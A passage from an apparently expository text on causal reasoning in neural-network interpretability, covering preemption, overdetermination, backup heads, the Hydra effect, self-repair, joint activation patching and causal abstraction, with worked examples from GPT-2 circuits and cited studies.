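The readout is the same as before for every combination of a₁ and a₂, but the causal structure is now that of the two assassins. Philosophers call this structure early preemption because the main cause stops the backup before the effect occurs.

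| Test | a₁ | a₂ | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove unit 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove unit 1, hold b at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we hold b at its actual value, the readout depends on unit 1, so unit 1's activity is a cause by itself. The readout does not depend on unit 2, whichever variables we hold at their actual values, so unit 2's activity is neither a cause nor part of one.

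*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. Either her gender or her bad credit was enough for a refusal. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still refused, and better credit would not have helped her as a woman. But Alice never failed a credit check, because the bank never ran one. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender caused the refusal and her credit did not.

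A researcher who recorded only a₁, a₂ and y could not tell the overdetermined network from the one with an idle backup, so leaving b out of the model would change the verdict, as leaving out the hits did in the rock-throwing example. In a network, though, whether unit b exists is a matter of fact, and the researcher can check whether it turns on when unit 1 is off.

Hitchcock's test for an active route holds other variables at their actual values, so neither unit has an active route to the readout in the overdetermined case. To cover such cases, he added the weakly active route, which allows other variables to take values they did not actually have. The readout depends on a₁ when a₂ is set to 0, and vice versa, so each unit's activity counts as a separate cause.

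Without a further limit, that option would also count the idle backup as a cause, because the readout depends on a₂ when a₁ is held at 0. Hitchcock therefore allows only values in his "redundancy range", which leave everything on the tested route unchanged. He excludes setting a₁ to 0 because that would switch b, which is on the backup's route, from 0 to 1.

Halpern shows how this kind of restriction can fail in a similar proposal by Ned Hall. In Halpern's example, two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote to pass, and a machine counts the votes before the outcome is decided. Changing one vote lowers the count from 2 to 1, so the restriction rules out that change and neither vote qualifies as a cause. The two-unit network would have the same problem if the sum a₁ + a₂ were itself a variable, as it would be if both units wrote to the residual stream.

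Halpern's definition is hard to apply in practice because a thorough search has to try every set of variables that one might hold fixed. For one of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, there are 2¹⁴³ (about 10⁴³) sets of other heads. Urbaniak and colleagues sample these sets and average the results into a graded score. They prove that under certain conditions the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense, or part of one. But if only a few sets reveal that the outcome depends on the candidate, a limited sample may miss them.

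### Total, direct and path-specific effects

Holding b at 0 isolated what unit 1 does through its own connection to the readout. Statisticians have names for effects measured with different things held fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains them with an example from Hesslow. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots), but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking the pill and being pregnant each add 3 to a risk score, and that a particular woman will become pregnant unless she takes the pill. With B for the pill, P for pregnancy and T for the score,

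P := 1 − B

T := 3B + 3P

| Effect of the pill | B in the equation for T | P | T | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no pill) | 0 | 1 | 3 | – |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Direct | 1 | 1, held fixed | 6 | +3 |
| Through pregnancy only | 0, held fixed | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Hitchcock calls the total effect the net effect, and the effects along the two separate paths component effects. The pill causes thrombosis along the direct path but has no net effect on it.

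Each of these quantities corresponds to a way of patching a network.

| Effect of a component | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Total | Replaces the component's output and lets everything downstream recompute |
| Direct | Replaces the output but holds every later component at its original activation |
| Indirect | Keeps the original output but gives later components the activations they would have after the patch |
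| Path-specific | Passes the new output only along a chosen route and holds everything off that route at its original activation |

The last of these is the path patching that Wang and colleagues used. The researcher first computes what the receiving component would do if only the chosen sender changed, and then inserts that result into another run.

Mueller calls the result of an ordinary patch an indirect effect, meaning the input's effect on the output through the patched component. The same number is also the component's total effect on the output, which can make the terms confusing.

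In the thrombosis example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but they don't always. In a case that Halpern raises against Hitchcock's definition, A switches on both B and C, and either of them is enough for D. Removing A removes D. But if we let the change pass through B alone, C stays on and so does D. The same happens if the change passes through C alone, because B stays on. Both path-specific effects are 0 although the total effect is −1, so Hitchcock's test, which checks one route at a time, wrongly implies that A is not a cause. If two attention heads carried copies of the same signal, a researcher who patched one path at a time would make the same mistake.

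### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit were early evidence of preemption in a language model. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had developed these backups because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout.

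They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the logit of the model's top prediction. To estimate each layer's direct effect, they converted its output directly into logits. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output at the last token with its output on 15 other prompts and recomputed the later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because replacing a layer's output also deprives later layers of the original.

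In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect. It was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated.

However, nearly all the compensation at layer 23 came from a different source. Late perceptron layers tend to *lower* the logit of the top prediction, and they lower it less when the attention layer that was raising it is removed. The effects alone cannot distinguish this from a backup, as an example with invented numbers shows.

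| Arrangement | The component adds | A later layer adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup, component removed | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Erasure, intact | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Erasure, component removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the component has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of −0.3 under both arrangements, but only the backup is a case of preemption. Under erasure, no other component takes over when this one is removed, and the later layer cancels most of the component's contribution even without an intervention.

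McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that produced the output is responsible for it or the circuits that would have compensated, and they suggest using Halpern's framework to decide. Suppose the model's prediction requires a sum of at least 0.5. In the backup arrangement, the model still makes the prediction when we remove the component. But if we also hold the later layer at its actual contribution of 0, the sum falls to 0 and the model no longer makes the prediction, so the component was a cause of it and the backup was not.

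Later work suggests that self-repair depends less on dedicated backup components than it first appeared. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads and measured the effect on text from across the models' training distribution. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

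They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation. Before computing logits, a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, which increases the effect of everything left in it. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the divisor by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 / 0.98, or about 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 rather than 0.5. The smaller divisor accounts for the difference, and no other component has compensated for the head. For one head they chose as an illustration, the divisor shrank on every token they examined when they inserted zeros, and on 91% of those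 tokens when they inserted resampled activations. The amount of repair can therefore depend on the inserted value.

The most recent study, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026), finds that layers counteract one another even without intervention. It compares what successive layers write to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of the families, layers in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tend to write a vector that partly opposes the previous layer's. The cosine similarity between the two vectors averages about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites.

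When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they cancelled the contribution, the next layer's output was often in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the network. They warn that cancelling a contribution puts the model in an unnatural state and that this reversal may have a separate cause. GPT-2 was one of the model families without the pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

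These corrections complicate the measurement of direct effects. If a researcher removes a layer's contribution and freezes the next layer, the next layer still cancels the contribution that was removed. The result still describes what the layer contributed to the intact run, but it does not reliably predict the effect of deleting the layer. The total effect is the right measure for that.

### Chains that do not carry through

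Lewis's definition of causation in terms of chains guarantees the natural conclusion that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. In Ned Hall's best-known counterexample, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

The contrasts in the boulder example match, unlike those in the purple flame, another apparent counterexample. The boulder fell rather than not, the hiker ducked rather than not, and the hiker survived rather than died. The difficulty is the same as in the thrombosis example. The boulder threatens the hiker by one path and saves the hiker by another, and the two cancel out. Lewis insisted that the boulder did cause the survival. He thought people deny this because they confuse what boulders generally do to hikers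 with what this one did.

According to Mueller, Halpern showed that if A causes B and B causes C, two conditions are enough to conclude that A causes C: A can bring about every value of B, and every causal path from A to C passes through B. The boulder example fails the second condition, because the boulder can reach the hiker's head without any ducking. Mueller expects most neurons and attention heads to fail it too, because many parallel paths connect one layer to the next. A layer's entire residual stream is a better candidate for B, but it is much harder to interpret.

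Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a very small language model that can continue a numbered list. An earlier study had mapped the circuit for this task using features from sparse autoencoders. One feature in layer 3 promotes the next item in a sequence, but it appeared in the circuit with no inputs because the study had not looked for features that mattered only to other features. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the readout and found features for particular numbers and for commas in layer 0, for lists of numbers in layer 1, and for increasing sequences in layer 2.

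Mueller also found features that respond to numbers inside citation markers, which reflect the texts in the sample more than they reflect counting. Including every local cause would make the graph unreadable, but he recommends keeping some and using varied texts to filter out those that matter only for a particular kind of input. Each arrow in a circuit should by default mean only that one component affects the next.

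### The same equations with different verdicts

The boulder raises a further problem, because its equations can match those for the two assassins exactly.

| Equation | Assassins | Hiker |
|---|---|---|
| c := 1 | A takes aim | The boulder falls |
| d := c | A's bullet flies | The hiker ducks |
| b := 1 − c | B fires | The path stays clear |
| e := max(d, b) | The dictator dies | The hiker survives |

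In both stories c, d and e are 1 and b is 0. If we hold b at 0 and set c to 0, then e becomes 0, so c caused e in both stories on Halpern's definition. Most people agree that A's taking aim caused the death, but they don't think the boulder caused the hiker's survival. Hall calls the structure of the hiker's story a short circuit, because the same event creates a threat and removes it.

No definition that uses only the equations and the actual values can tell the two stories apart, so several philosophers add information about which values are normal, or "default". Halpern combines his definition with a ranking of situations that he and Hitchcock developed, and ignores any test situation that is less normal than what actually happened. This rules out the test for the boulder, which requires a path that is blocked although no boulder fell, but allows the test for the assassin, which only requires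 that neither person shoots the dictator, as people normally behave.

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer reject this approach. They doubt that normality is one clear notion, and they argue that the troublesome pairs arise from inadequate models. One of these pairs involves the same equation as the two units, y = min(1, a₁ + a₂). A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the poisoner has decided not to add any poison. The person survives if there is an antidote or no poison. Both conditions hold, just as both units were active, yet the antidote seems to have contributed nothing.

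A richer model adds a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. In this case it neutralises none. The antidote then plays the same role as unit 2 in the network with the idle backup, and Halpern's definition no longer counts it even as part of a cause. If two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, there is no comparable variable to add, because both rocks do hit it.

This reply works well for the antidote but less well for the hiker. Suppose we add a variable for whether ducking saves the hiker from a boulder. If the path is blocked and the hiker doesn't duck, the hiker still dies, so the boulder still counts as a cause of survival. Blanchard and Schaffer would have to find another fault in that model.

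Defaults are even harder to identify in a network, where nothing corresponds to a promise or a law. Peter Menzies proposed holding other variables at their most normal values, even if those are not their actual values. For an activation, "normal" would presumably mean typical over some set of inputs. The choice of inputs would then determine whether the two units count as causes, since each would count if both were usually 0 and neither would if both were usually 1.

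### Looking for causes that a single patch misses

Mueller argues that searches which patch one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes. Backups are easier to find than overdetermining causes, because a researcher can remove the components already known to matter and see which others then affect the output. With overdetermination, the researcher has no known components to start from. Trying every combination is impossible, so Mueller suggests greedy searches, which build up a set one component at a time. He also recommends activating silent components, like the unit restored from zero in the example above, as well as removing active ones. To develop better methods, he proposes building overdetermination and preemption into small artificial networks.

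These puzzles concern causes that either produce an effect or don't. Mueller argues that the problem persists in another form when effects are matters of degree, as they are in a network. Suppose the readout of the two units levels off gradually instead of stopping at 1, according to y = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − 4(a₁ + a₂))).

| Active units | y |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.998 |
| One | 0.881 |
| Neither | 0.119 |

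Removing either unit alone now lowers the readout by 0.117, and removing both lowers it by 0.879, far more than twice as much. Each unit has a measurable effect, but a researcher who kept only components with an effect above 0.2 would discard both. Circuit studies usually apply such a threshold, which turns graded effects back into yes-or-no judgments.

In 2024 Mueller also conceded that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He wrote that when several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing just one has a visible effect. The Hydra effect does not qualify as simultaneous overdetermination, because the compensating layer changes its contribution only after the removal. To demonstrate it, researchers would need two components that have a far larger effect when removed together than when removed separately,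 even though neither becomes more active when the other is gone. Two heads in the same layer cannot compensate for each other in this way, since neither receives the other's output, but researchers would still have to rule out compensation by later layers.

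## Testing whether a measured effect survives changes elsewhere

Removing two components together can have a much larger effect than their separate effects suggest, so it is risky to reuse an effect size measured by patching one component. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan ask whether patching a head, X, that changes the logit difference by 0.5 would still do so if an earlier head had produced a different output.

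The effect is 0.5 when the earlier head has the output it normally produces on that input. "Head X contributes 0.5" is a broader claim about how X and the earlier head combine, and it is true only if X makes the same difference whatever the earlier head outputs. Anyone who uses a circuit to predict the result of a further change relies on this claim.

Engineers face the same problem. The statistician George Box, in *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box*, describes a bearing that lasts five times as long if its makers increase both the heat treatment of the inner ring and the osculation of the outer ring (how closely its groove fits the balls). Companies had made such bearings for decades, and Box thinks they missed the improvement because most engineers varied one factor at a time.

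### Two mechanisms that no single-site patch can separate

Let a be the output of an earlier site A and b the output of a later site B, each measured from its clean value, the value on the original run. Both are therefore 0 to begin with. When a researcher patches A, B recomputes to the same value, so b = a. Here are two rival accounts of the readout:

f = a + b

g = a + b + a(b − a)

| Experiment | a | b | f | g |
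|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

An ordinary patch of A makes b equal to a, and a patch of B leaves a at 0. The extra term a(b − a) is zero in both cases, so no single-site patch of any size can distinguish f from g. Their outputs differ, however, when a is 1 and b is 2.

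Kadu and colleagues call the states that an experiment produces its reachable states. For single-site patching, these are the points on the lines b = a and a = 0. A "mechanism" here is a function that predicts the readout from the two outputs, so two algorithms that make the same predictions count as one mechanism. The blind space consists of the differences between candidate mechanisms that are zero at every reachable state, such as a(b − a). The researcher has to decide which functions are candidates, because otherwise some function would always fit every run so far and take arbitrary values elsewhere. Given a set of candidates, the blind space depends only on the reachable states, so before looking at any readouts, a researcher can work out which mechanisms the experiment could never distinguish.

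Holding B at its clean value while patching A, as one does to measure a direct effect, separates f from g. But a researcher who ran only that patch and the patches of B would miss a different term, ab. Even a researcher who ran all three kinds of patch would miss ab(b − a), because it is zero whenever a is 0, b is 0 or b equals a. Detecting it requires setting A and B at the same time, which is called joint patching. At a = 1 and b = 2, this term adds 2 to the readout.

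*Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf, 2025) gives an example of the same problem in causal models generally. A switch C comes on at random, and A₁ copies it. A₂ can come on only if A₁ and C are both on. The outcome requires A₁, A₂ and C in one model but only A₂ and C in the other, with an element of chance in both. The models look the same in observational data because A₂ never comes on without A₁. Forcing A₁ off also turns A₂ off, so the outcome never occurs in either model. Forcing A₂ on leaves A₁ as a copy of C, so A₁ is on whenever C is, and both models require C. The models can be told apart only by forcing A₁ off and A₂ on together, since the outcome then sometimes occurs in the second model but never in the first.

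Kekić and colleagues also prove that single-variable experiments and ordinary observations are enough if the variables' contributions add up and the variables cover the same range of values in every experiment. A researcher can test whether contributions add up in a network.

### The four-point contrast

Write Y(u, v) for the readout when the researcher sets A to u and B to v, with 0 standing for a clean output. While A is clean, changing B to v has the effect

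Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0).

Once A is at u, the same change to B has the effect

Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0).

The four-point contrast is the second effect minus the first:

Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).

It is zero exactly when B's effect is the same in both cases. For the two mechanisms above, with u = 1 and v = 2:

f: 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0

g: 4 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 2

Under g, changing B raises the readout by 2 when A is clean and by 4 when A has changed. Single-site patching provides only two of the four numbers in the formula, one from the clean run and one from patching B. Patching A alone gives Y(1, 1), which does not appear in the formula, so the test needs two more runs for each pair of values. Statisticians already used the formula to study interactions between causes. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* presents a version that goes back to Tyler VanderWeele.

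Overdetermination also produces a nonzero contrast. In the earlier example with y = min(1, a₁ + a₂), the readout is 0 when both units are removed and 1 otherwise, so the contrast is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. In the version where the readout levels off gradually, the contrast is 0.119 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.998 = −0.645.

That last result depends on the choice of readout. If y is the probability of one of two answers, a researcher could instead measure the logit difference, which is 6 with both units active, 2 with only one and −2 with neither. The contrast is then −2 − 2 − 2 + 6 = 0. The units' effects add up in logits but not in probability, so anyone who claims that an effect carries over has to specify the readout.

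### How much single-site patching can miss

A connection is affine if B's recomputed output is a straight-line function of A's, as in b = a. For affine connections, Kadu and colleagues calculate how much of a class of mechanisms falls in the blind space. Their class contains every polynomial of degree three or less, each of which has ten coefficients when there are two sites.

Single-site patching tests only states on two straight lines, which meet at the clean state. A cubic in a and b has ten coefficients. Along each line it reduces to a cubic with four coefficients, and the two lines share the clean value, so the experiment gives seven independent constraints on the ten unknowns. It cannot detect a(b − a), or that term multiplied by a or by b, because all three are zero on both lines.

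| Sites | Coefficients | Independent facts from single-site patching | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |

Jointly patching every combination of four values at each site would determine all the coefficients. That takes 16 settings for two sites and 1,024 for five. The percentages count unknowns, so they don't show how likely a given network is to contain a hidden interaction.

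Fewer hidden terms are possible when the connection from A to B is curved. A hidden term has to be zero whenever B alone is patched, and also everywhere along the path that B follows as A changes. For the normalisation steps that Kadu and colleagues analyse, the simplest polynomial that meets both conditions has degree 5. For their softmax and gated connections, no polynomial does. These proofs concern idealised pairs of sites and don't show that any real transformer has an exact blind spot.

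Kadu and colleagues measured trained models in 185 runs of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on five tasks. In each run, they patched two attention layers, separately and jointly, and reduced each layer's output to one number, its projection onto the direction that separates the two answer words. The recomputed outputs were scattered around a line instead of lying exactly on it, so single-site patching could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic mechanisms.

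The evidence can still be weak. If B recomputed to 1.1 instead of 1 when a is 1, f and g would differ there by only 0.1, compared with 1 at the joint setting where b is 2. Kadu and colleagues estimated the equivalent of a(b − a) for each run and compared its mean square in the two kinds of experiment. The mean square was more than ten times larger under joint patching in 171 of the 185 runs, which corresponds to a factor of more than about three in root mean square. In 180 runs, the ratio was higher than for 95% of randomly chosen cubic terms. For the plain product ab, which ignores how A affects B, the ratio exceeded ten in 144 runs.

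These figures show what each experiment could detect, not whether the models contain such an interaction. Kadu and colleagues chose the analysis after inspecting the data, and many runs share prompts. They also warn that reducing a layer's output to one coordinate can discard an interaction.

The range of inserted values also matters, because high powers grow quickly outside the normal range. The single-site patches went beyond the activations of the two prompts by half the distance between them. When the joint patches stayed at the second prompt's activations, 105 runs seemed to contain a term that joint patching tested less well than single-site patching, but only 9 did when the ranges matched.

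### A test on the indirect-object circuit

The four-point contrast doesn't require a choice of coordinates, since software can insert entire output vectors and record the logit difference. Kadu and colleagues applied it to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, where S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Site A was one of the four S-inhibition heads, and site B one of the three name movers. With three prompts, this gave 36 combinations, 31 of which ran without error and had enough variation in the readout to analyse. They tried 256 joint settings for each combination.

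In the median case, the contrast had a root mean square of 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. If X were such a head, its measured effect of 0.5 would usually be off by about 0.013. The largest contrast for a single setting within a combination was typically 17.4% of the name mover's effect, which would be an error of 0.087 for X.

The extra runs were necessary to learn this. When the researchers fitted cubic polynomials to the single-site data and used them to predict the contrasts, the median error was 7.45 logits, while predicting zero gave an error of 0.010.

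Kadu and colleagues then set two criteria and tested them on 24 new prompts built from eight sentence templates. The contrast had to stay below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the name mover's swing (the full range of its effect over all the inserted values). All eight templates met both criteria. The first was easy to meet, because 0.10 is more than ten times the median they had already seen. The second is more informative, but the swing was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the first experiment, so 1% of the swing is roughly 6.5% of that effect.

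They also tested whether the contrasts were larger for these heads than for heads with no known role in the task. As controls, they paired the same name movers with four heads from the first four layers. Rounding error could have accounted for a noticeable part of most control contrasts. Only 111 of 268 exceeded ten times the rounding error, compared with all 281 for the S-inhibition heads. The comparison is therefore unresolved. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the control heads come from much earlier layers. The plan required every criterion to be met, so they still describe the result as exploratory. It covers one small model and one kind of connection.

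### When the later head can respond

Because the researchers set the name mover's output themselves in this test, the contrast shows how the readout combines the two heads' outputs, but not whether the S-inhibition head changes the name mover's output. In Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit, S-inhibition heads work by changing the output of name movers.

An additive readout does not guarantee that a measured effect survives changes elsewhere. Suppose Y := a + b and b := 2a, where a and b are now the activations themselves and a is 1 on the original run. Lowering b from 2 to 0 reduces Y by 2 whatever a is, so the contrast is zero. But if the researcher removes A first, b also falls to 0, and removing B then leaves Y unchanged.

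Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied the indirect-object circuit while letting later components recompute. They inserted activations from sentences with three unrelated names and compared each head's effect before and after patching other heads, across 1,000 pairs of prompts.

| Patched component | Other components already patched | Effect on logit difference without the other patch | Effect with it |
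|---|---|---|---|
| Head 10.10, backup name mover | The three name movers | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Head 10.2, backup name mover | The three name movers | −0.05 | −0.31 |
| Head 11.2, backup name mover | The three name movers | +0.36 | −0.24 |
| Head 10.7, negative name mover | S-inhibition head 8.6 | +1.25 | +0.62 |
| All heads outside the circuit | All 26 heads in the circuit | −1.44 | +1.08 |

The effect of head 10.10 carries over when the name movers are removed, while that of head 10.7 halves. Head 11.2 hurts performance in the intact model but helps after the removal, so a circuit that listed it as harmful would be right only about the intact model. In the last row, patching all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, which is oddly less than the 4.75 from patching the circuit alone.

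These results are compatible with the small contrasts for forced outputs. Head 10.7 is not one of the name movers in that test, and here it could respond to the loss of the S-inhibition signal.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show that the gap between noising and denoising is a four-point contrast, whose second variable is everything the input affects without going through the patched head. Noising name mover 9.9 lowered the logit difference by 0.29, while denoising it raised the difference by 2.58. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026), which used mean ablation, likewise found that patching this head alone had almost no effect, although the head contributed in pairs.

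The interaction cannot exceed the product of three quantities: how far the patch moves the head's output, how far the change of input moves everything else, and how sharply the later computation curves. It should therefore be small for closely matched prompts. In GPT-2 small, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996) on subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the indirect-object task with unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509. The singular and plural sentences about the manager are therefore a favourable case for reusing single-site results.

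A change in a head's effect can also reveal what the head does. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the name movers together with their eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. It measured every other head's effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the heads removed were instead three unrelated ones whose removal did similar damage, the 94% fell to 40%, so the growth depended on which heads were missing.

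Some of those heads may have been classified as backups because of the value that was inserted. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight, including head 10.10, had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were patched. Gong and colleagues set heads to zero and measured the whole output distribution, which may explain the difference.

Their method requires a known set of heads to remove first. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that does not. It jointly patches many sampled sets of heads, while holding some later heads at their original outputs, to find which heads belong to the sets with the largest effects. On the indirect-object circuit, ordinary patching gives the backups a larger effect as a group than the name movers (0.74 against 0.14). Holding later heads fixed reverses the order, with 1.16 for the name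 movers and 0.60 for the backups. In tests on three models, removing the circuits found this way disrupted the task more than removing those found by fast gradient-based approximations, and at least as much as those found by exact patching of one head at a time.

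## Testing whether activations carry a higher-level variable

The patches described so far replaced parts of a network, such as a head's output, but researchers usually want to explain a network in more abstract terms. For example, in Wang and colleagues' account of the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads carry a signal about which name occurs twice. That signal is a higher-level variable, meaning it belongs to a simplified account of the computation. To use it in an explanation, a researcher has to show that particular activations have the role the explanation gives it.

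### A network that adds three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain how to test this with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. A person might add the first two and then the third, which gives a simple causal model (the "algorithm" below):

S := x + y

T := S + z

The hypothesis is that some site in the network carries S. To test it, the researcher runs the network on a base input and replaces the activation at the site with its activation on a source input. This interchange intervention is ordinary activation patching in the network, but the researcher also performs it on the algorithm to get a prediction. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). S is 4 + 5 = 9 in the source, so the researcher sets S to 9 in the algorithm and leaves z at 3. The prediction is 12, which differs from the sums of the base (6) and the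 source (15).

Causal abstraction is the general form of this requirement. Geiger and colleagues define it in terms of an alignment, which assigns each variable of the algorithm its own set of activations, together with a function that translates those activations into the variable's values. Activations with no counterpart in the algorithm are ignored. Let τ be the complete translation, and let i be an intervention on the network that corresponds to an intervention i* on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every such pair,

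τ(network after i) = algorithm after i*.

On the left, the researcher intervenes in the network and then translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention into "set S to 9" and carries it out in the algorithm.

Real networks rarely match the algorithm after every interchange intervention, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of these interventions after which the two give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, this is the algorithm's accuracy at predicting the unpatched network's output.

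Interchange interventions also provide a way to translate activations into values of S. Since S is 9 on the input (4, 5, 6), the site's activation on that input stands for S = 9. Geiger and colleagues point out that this translation fails if two inputs with different values of S produce the same activation, in which case the algorithm is not an abstraction under that alignment.

The 2021 paper applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset with many quantifiers and negations. A classifier based on the language model BERT got 88% of the hardest test items right, and a simpler recurrent network got 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT classifier partly followed a tree-shaped logical algorithm but revealed no such structure in the recurrent network.

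### Three ways to set S to 9

The sources (3, 6, 6) and (9, 0, 6) also have S = 9, so the algorithm predicts 12 for them too. Whether the network agrees depends on what happens after the site. Suppose that the site consists of two units, a := x and b := y, and that a third unit, c, lies outside it. Here are two networks that add correctly on every input:

Network A: c := z, T := a + b + c

Network B: c := z − x, T := 2a + b + c

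In Network B, the extra x in 2a cancels the −x in c. The table shows the output on the base input (1, 2, 3) after replacing a and b.

| Source | S | Algorithm | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| (3, 6, 6) | 9 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| (9, 0, 6) | 9 | 12 | 12 | 20 |

Network A passes, although neither unit holds the sum. Nothing downstream depends on whether the pair is (3, 6) or (9, 0), so we can treat both as S = 9. But a perfect score doesn't show that the network has already added x and y at that site. To find out whether it has, a researcher has to test rival algorithms. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) does this for a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers. It compares five hypotheses about each layer: that the network has added nothing yet, that it has added one of the three possible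 pairs, or that it has added all three numbers.

Network B fails, even though a probe (a small model trained to predict a variable from activations) would recover S perfectly from the site as a + b. It fails because the three sources have different effects, so "set S to 9" does not name a single intervention. The output matches the algorithm only when the source and the base have the same first number. With random digits that happens one time in ten, so the network's interchange intervention accuracy is 10% despite its perfect addition. If the researcher used only sources with the same first number as the base, the accuracy would be 100%.

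Total cholesterol, the example from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), is ambiguous in the same way as S in Network B. As a result, according to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), some experiments that raised total cholesterol through diet found less heart disease, and others found more. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) uses a simplified model in which each kind of cholesterol is either 0 or 1. A total of 1 gives a 90% risk of heart disease if it comes from the harmful kind and a 10% risk if it comes from the protective kind, so an algorithm that contains only the total can't reproduce both risks.

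One remedy is to specify how to carry out the intervention. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires this of anyone who proposes a higher-level model, and notes that total cholesterol may work tolerably well if the experimenter prescribes only diets with similar effects. In Network B, the rule could be to keep a fixed and change b until a + b = 9. On the base input, the site then holds (1, 8), and the output is 2 + 8 + 2 = 12 whichever source supplied the 9. Under this rule, Network B carries S after all. However, the rule sometimes requires activations that no input produces. For example, if x is 9 and S is to be 0, b must be −9.

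The ambiguity is easy to miss. Geiger and colleagues illustrate abstraction with a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂:

p := max(0, x₁ − x₂)

q := max(0, x₂ − x₁)

r := x₁ + x₂

output := (p + q + r) / 2

They combine p and q into one yes-or-no variable, whether the first number is the larger, and present this simplified model as an abstraction of the network. On the input (5, 3), p is 2, q is 0, r is 8 and the output is 5. If we replace p and q with their values from the input (9, 2), which are 7 and 0, the network outputs 7.5. The simplified model still predicts 5, because the first number is the larger in both inputs. It is right about every unpatched run, but it omits the size of the difference between the two numbers, which affects patched runs.

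### Searching for the right direction

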